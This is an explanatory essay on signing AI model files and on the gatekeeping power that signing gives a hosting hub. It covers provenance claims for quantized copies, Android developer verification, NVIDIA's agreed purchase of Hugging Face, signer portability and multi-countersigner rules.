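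Quantization changes the weights. A 4-bit copy can store only sixteen values within each small group of weights, so 0.412 and 0.437 might both become 0.4. Nobody can recover the original weights from the copy and hash them. Small changes in behaviour are also normal after quantization, so a user who notices one has little reason to suspect a swap. The best remaining check is to repeat the conversion, as Liu and Tsai did.

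The hub can't honestly sign a quantized copy as Marlpit's own release, but it can sign a statement in its own name of how it made the copy. CoSAI calls this a provenance claim. It names a model X, the process P that produced it, the inputs I, and the identity A that vouches for the claim. For a 4-bit copy of Marlpit's model, the claim could contain:

| Part of the claim | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model X | Root hash of the 4-bit files, 39ad…6b12 |
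| Process P | Name and version of the converter, its settings and the build environment |
| Inputs I | Marlpit's version 1.2, root hash 7be2…90c4, and the hash of any sample text used to decide how to round the weights |
| Identity A | The hub |

A user can compare the input hash with the one on Marlpit's website and then repeat the conversion. If the result differs from the hub's 4-bit files, the hub either left something out of its statement or signed a false one. One person who repeats the conversion can reassure everyone whose files have the same root hash. A match shows that the hub followed its stated procedure, but the copy could still behave worse than the original, especially if the hub chose the settings or sample text badly.

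The hub should make each conversion once and give everyone the same files. If it built a separate copy for each customer's hardware, two customers whose files had different hashes would have no reason to be suspicious, and a targeted swap would be very hard to find.

OMS signatures don't yet offer all of this. CoSAI reported in 2025 that the signing library's developers aimed to support signed provenance claims in future releases.

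Marlpit can also sign the most popular conversions itself. CoSAI wants publishers to sign every model they derive from another, including quantized ones, and Sharif's proposal covers signatures on both full-precision and quantized weights. Marlpit could repeat the hub's 4-bit conversion and sign the hub's files if the results match. The hub would still provide each format, but it could no longer change the 4-bit copy without invalidating Marlpit's signature.

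## The power a platform gains by signing

A hub can already delete Marlpit's model from its own site, but Marlpit can then put the files on another hub or its own website, and they will still load. If the programs people use to load models start to require the hub's signature, the hub can refuse to sign a model and so block it wherever those programs run, even on computers that got the files elsewhere.

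The hub could also withdraw a signature it has already made. If its signatures expire after a few months, it could instead not renew one, which would attract less attention because nobody has to announce a decision.

Hardly any software checks model signatures today, so the power to block models through signing is still hypothetical. Apple already has this power over Mac apps and has mostly used it against malware, as in the Shlayer and OpenAI cases, though one of its automated systems also disabled a legitimate developer's apps. A developer blocked this way can't get around it by signing again, because Apple also issues the certificates. A hub with the same power could block an honest lab's model as quickly as a thief's, within hours.

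### Android developer verification

Google began using a broader form of this power on 30 September 2026. Its *Android developer verification timeline* requires every app to be "registered to a developer with a verified identity" before people can install it on a certified Android device. The Hacker News (2026) cites an estimate that certified devices, which ship with Google's services, make up more than 95% of Android devices outside China.

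Android's developer verification rule started in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, at Google Play and six phone makers' stores. *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the rule will expand to all countries from January 2027 and, over several months, to every source of apps.

To register, a developer normally pays a fee, accepts Google's terms, shows government ID, and lists the unique identifier of each app. Keep Android Open, a campaign against the rule, says the developer must also provide evidence of the app's signing key. Google doesn't need to hold that key or sign anything, yet it decides which apps install normally. A platform therefore keeps its veto even when publishers sign for themselves, if users' software accepts only signers on the platform's list. A hub that ran a directory of model signers, as PEP 480 proposed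 for Python packages, could block Marlpit by removing it from the directory.

Google says the rule will remove "the cover of anonymity from bad actors". If Google knows who wrote an app, a banned malware author should find it harder to return under a new name. Forsythe reports that Google found over 90 times more malware from sideloaded sources, meaning those outside an official store, than on Google Play. The figure is a good reason to worry about sideloading, but it doesn't show how far registration would reduce that malware.

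The best-known objector is F-Droid, a non-profit store with about 5,000 open-source apps. *Open-Source Android Apps at Risk Under Google's New Decree* (Ticong, 2025) quotes an F-Droid board member who called the rule a "choke point". According to Android Authority, F-Droid answers the security argument by pointing out that Google Play has hosted malicious apps and that Google's Play Protect scanner can already remove harmful ones. The first point is weak, because Google Play can host some malware and still be far safer than sideloading. The second is better, because scanning an app doesn't require knowing who wrote it.

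F-Droid's more practical objection concerns signing identities, and it arises partly because F-Droid itself signs apps. It builds each app from source and signs it with its own key, unless the build is reproducible, in which case it can distribute the app with the developer's signature. F-Droid says it can't make developers register, and it refuses to register their apps' identifiers itself because this would "effectively seize exclusive distribution rights" to other people's work. daily.dev's *F-Droid says Google's Android developer verification plan is an 'existential' threat* summarises a further complaint, that the plan enforces a single signature for each app and so breaks copies signed by other stores.

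People who make quantized copies of models could have the same problem if loading programs accepted only one signer per model name. The problem would be less serious for them because they could publish the copies under their own model names.

Google has made concessions. Students and hobbyists can share an app with up to 50 devices without paying the fee or showing ID. Experienced users can still install unregistered apps through what Google calls an "advanced flow". *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026) describes this flow as deliberately adding friction, and the Keep Android Open campaign counts nine steps, including a 24-hour wait. By the campaign's own account, a user who completes the steps can allow unregistered apps indefinitely, so its claim that there is "no opt-out" is an exaggeration. But the campaign also points out that the process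 runs through Google Play Services, which Google can change without updating the operating system. Developers who depend on the exception therefore can't be sure it will last.

According to Pogorelec, Google says registered apps account for over 99% of Android installs. Most people will therefore notice nothing, and the burden falls on developers who haven't registered. Some of them just haven't filled in the form, but others, such as the author of a privacy app in a country that punishes such work, may have good reasons to stay anonymous.

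### NVIDIA's agreement to buy Hugging Face

In September 2026, NVIDIA announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12,930,300,000. NVIDIA already signs the models in its own catalog, so the deal would put a company that signs models in charge of the largest hub. Nusca (2026) writes in *It's official* that Hugging Face reportedly turned down a $500 million investment from NVIDIA in 2025 because its founders didn't want NVIDIA to become the largest minority shareholder.

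NVIDIA has promised that Hugging Face will:

- remain an open platform and support open models "from every model builder"
- keep working with different clouds and different makers' chips
- not require anyone to use NVIDIA's computing hardware

The announcement doesn't mention signing, and neither company appears to have announced a plan to sign other publishers' models on Hugging Face or to make users' software require signatures. If NVIDIA wanted to do this, owning the hub would make it much easier. NVIDIA already has signing keys and a working signing process, and Hugging Face writes the standard functions for downloading models from the hub, so the same company could make the signatures and write the software that requires them.

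The deal still needs regulators' approval, and NVIDIA expects it to close in the first half of 2027. The US Justice Department has asked whether NVIDIA would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and could use the hub to hurt rivals, according to Stan (2026) in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. According to 方 (2026) in *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭*, as of 29 October the department had not publicly challenged the deal or issued a second request, the formal demand for information that begins an in-depth merger review.

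The department is also examining NVIDIA's 2025 purchase of SchedMD, which makes open-source software for scheduling work on supercomputers. 鲍 notes in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事* that NVIDIA promised to keep access open in that case too, and that an investigation isn't evidence of wrongdoing.

NVIDIA probably has little reason to block models outright. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* quotes Jed Ellerbroek, a portfolio manager, who argues that NVIDIA benefits when competition makes models cheaper, because more of the money then goes to chips. Another investor says that staying neutral will keep developers on the hub. Less obvious favouritism seems more plausible. If software required the hub's signature, the hub could sign models tuned for NVIDIA's chips immediately and make versions for a rival's chips wait a week. Outsiders would struggle to prove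 that the delay was deliberate, and NVIDIA's pledges don't clearly forbid it. The pledges also describe what NVIDIA "will not" do, the kind of promise Murphy objected to when Google made one to app developers.

The purchase would also reduce the number of independent signers. Suppose a bank accepts NVIDIA's repackaged version of Llama only if Hugging Face has countersigned it. After the purchase, both signatures would come from companies under the same owner. Labs that sign with accounts outside the hub would remain independent signers, since the purchase wouldn't let NVIDIA sign for them.

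### Leaving a hub without losing the signer's name

Suppose Marlpit falls out with its hub and moves to another. Its old versions should still verify if users have kept the files and signatures, unless the old hub revokes a key it controls. Whether Marlpit can sign new versions under the same identity depends on the signing arrangement.

| Arrangement | Can Marlpit keep the same signer after leaving? |
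|---|---|
| A key that the hub owns | No |
| A key that the hub keeps for each publisher | Only if the hub hands over the key |
| The hub vouches for the uploader's identity | No, because only the hub can issue tokens for that identity |
| Marlpit's account at an independent login provider | Yes, as long as the provider keeps the account open |
| Marlpit's own long-lived key | Yes |

If Marlpit can't take its signing key with it when it leaves a hub, it has to persuade every company that trusts it to accept a new signer. The more users Marlpit has, the harder it is to leave. The hub could therefore charge higher fees or impose worse terms without ever refusing to sign.

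An exportable key makes leaving easier, but Marlpit can't be sure that the hub has destroyed its own copy. It would be safer for the hub to use the old key once more to sign a statement naming a new key that only Marlpit holds. Users' software could then accept the change automatically, as Android phones do when an app's old key has signed the new one. The hub should agree to this in advance, because it has little reason to help once a publisher has decided to leave.

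A hub that vouches for identities has no key to export, and Marlpit couldn't take its name at the hub's domain with it if it left. If the hub later gave the same username to someone else, the new owner could sign as the old Marlpit, so such a hub should never reuse usernames.

Even an account at an independent provider isn't fully portable. When Sigstore checks a signature, it treats releases@marlpit.example logged in through Google as a different signer from the same address logged in through Microsoft. Google could also suspend the account. IBM avoids this by running its own login provider, which is too much work for a team of five.

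Marlpit could instead sign its releases through Sigstore and keep a backup key offline. With its first release, it would sign a statement authorizing the backup key to announce a new signer. It has to do this early because it couldn't use its account to name a successor after losing it. The developers of loading programs would also have to support such statements.

### Limits on the power to refuse

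The platform's power depends largely on who decides to require its signature. A bank that requires the hub's countersignature on its own servers can drop the rule if the hub behaves badly. But if a popular loading library requires it by default, most users will never change the setting, which gives the hub a veto over what they load. The library should therefore let users accept other sources without making them wait a day.

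Users' software should also be able to verify signatures without contacting the hub. The publisher's signature, the countersignature and any log proofs can be included with the model, and the software can store the public keys it needs. The hub then can't disable a downloaded model by closing an account or shutting down its servers. Offline checking also protects privacy. Axios quotes an analyst who expects NVIDIA to learn from the deal which models and datasets are becoming popular. If software contacted the hub every time it loaded a model, the hub's owner could also learn which models each company runs.

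The disadvantage is that withdrawal is slow, as with Apple's stapled tickets. Software could check for withdrawal notices whenever it is online and show the reason for each one. Blocking malware automatically makes sense, but a company should decide for itself how to handle a licensing dispute.

Accepting several countersigners would weaken each one's veto. They wouldn't all have to host the model. A university or security company could download it, verify Marlpit's signature, scan the files and sign the results, though only the hub could confirm which account uploaded the files.

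Suppose each countersigner wrongly refuses 2% of good models and wrongly approves 10% of bad ones, and that their mistakes are independent. These rates are invented, but they show how the rule matters:

| Signatures required | Refusals needed to block a model | Good models blocked | Bad models approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only countersigner's | 1 | 2% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 3 | Less than 0.001% | 27% |
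| Any two of three | 2 | 0.12% | 2.8% |
| All three | 1 | 5.9% | 0.1% |

Requiring signatures from two of three countersigners catches more bad models than relying on one, and it prevents any single countersigner from blocking a model. Requiring all three catches even more bad models but gives each countersigner a veto. The two-of-three rule loses some of its advantage if all three use the same scanner, have the same owner, or take orders from the same government, so a company should choose countersigners that differ in these ways.

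A hub should also publish its grounds for refusal, such as an invalid publisher signature, malware, a stolen account or a court order. It should tell the publisher which ground applies and let someone who did not make the decision hear any appeal. A public list of refusals and waiting times would help outsiders see whether the hub treats its owner's competitors worse. Some entries would have to omit details, for example while the hub investigates a stolen account.

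The hub can avoid many refusals by signing a record of what it found instead of signing only models it approves of. If a scanner reports malware in Marlpit's configuration file, the hub can record that result in its countersignature. Users' software would block the model by default, but Marlpit could see which scanner flagged which file. A company that had investigated and found a false alarm could still load the model.
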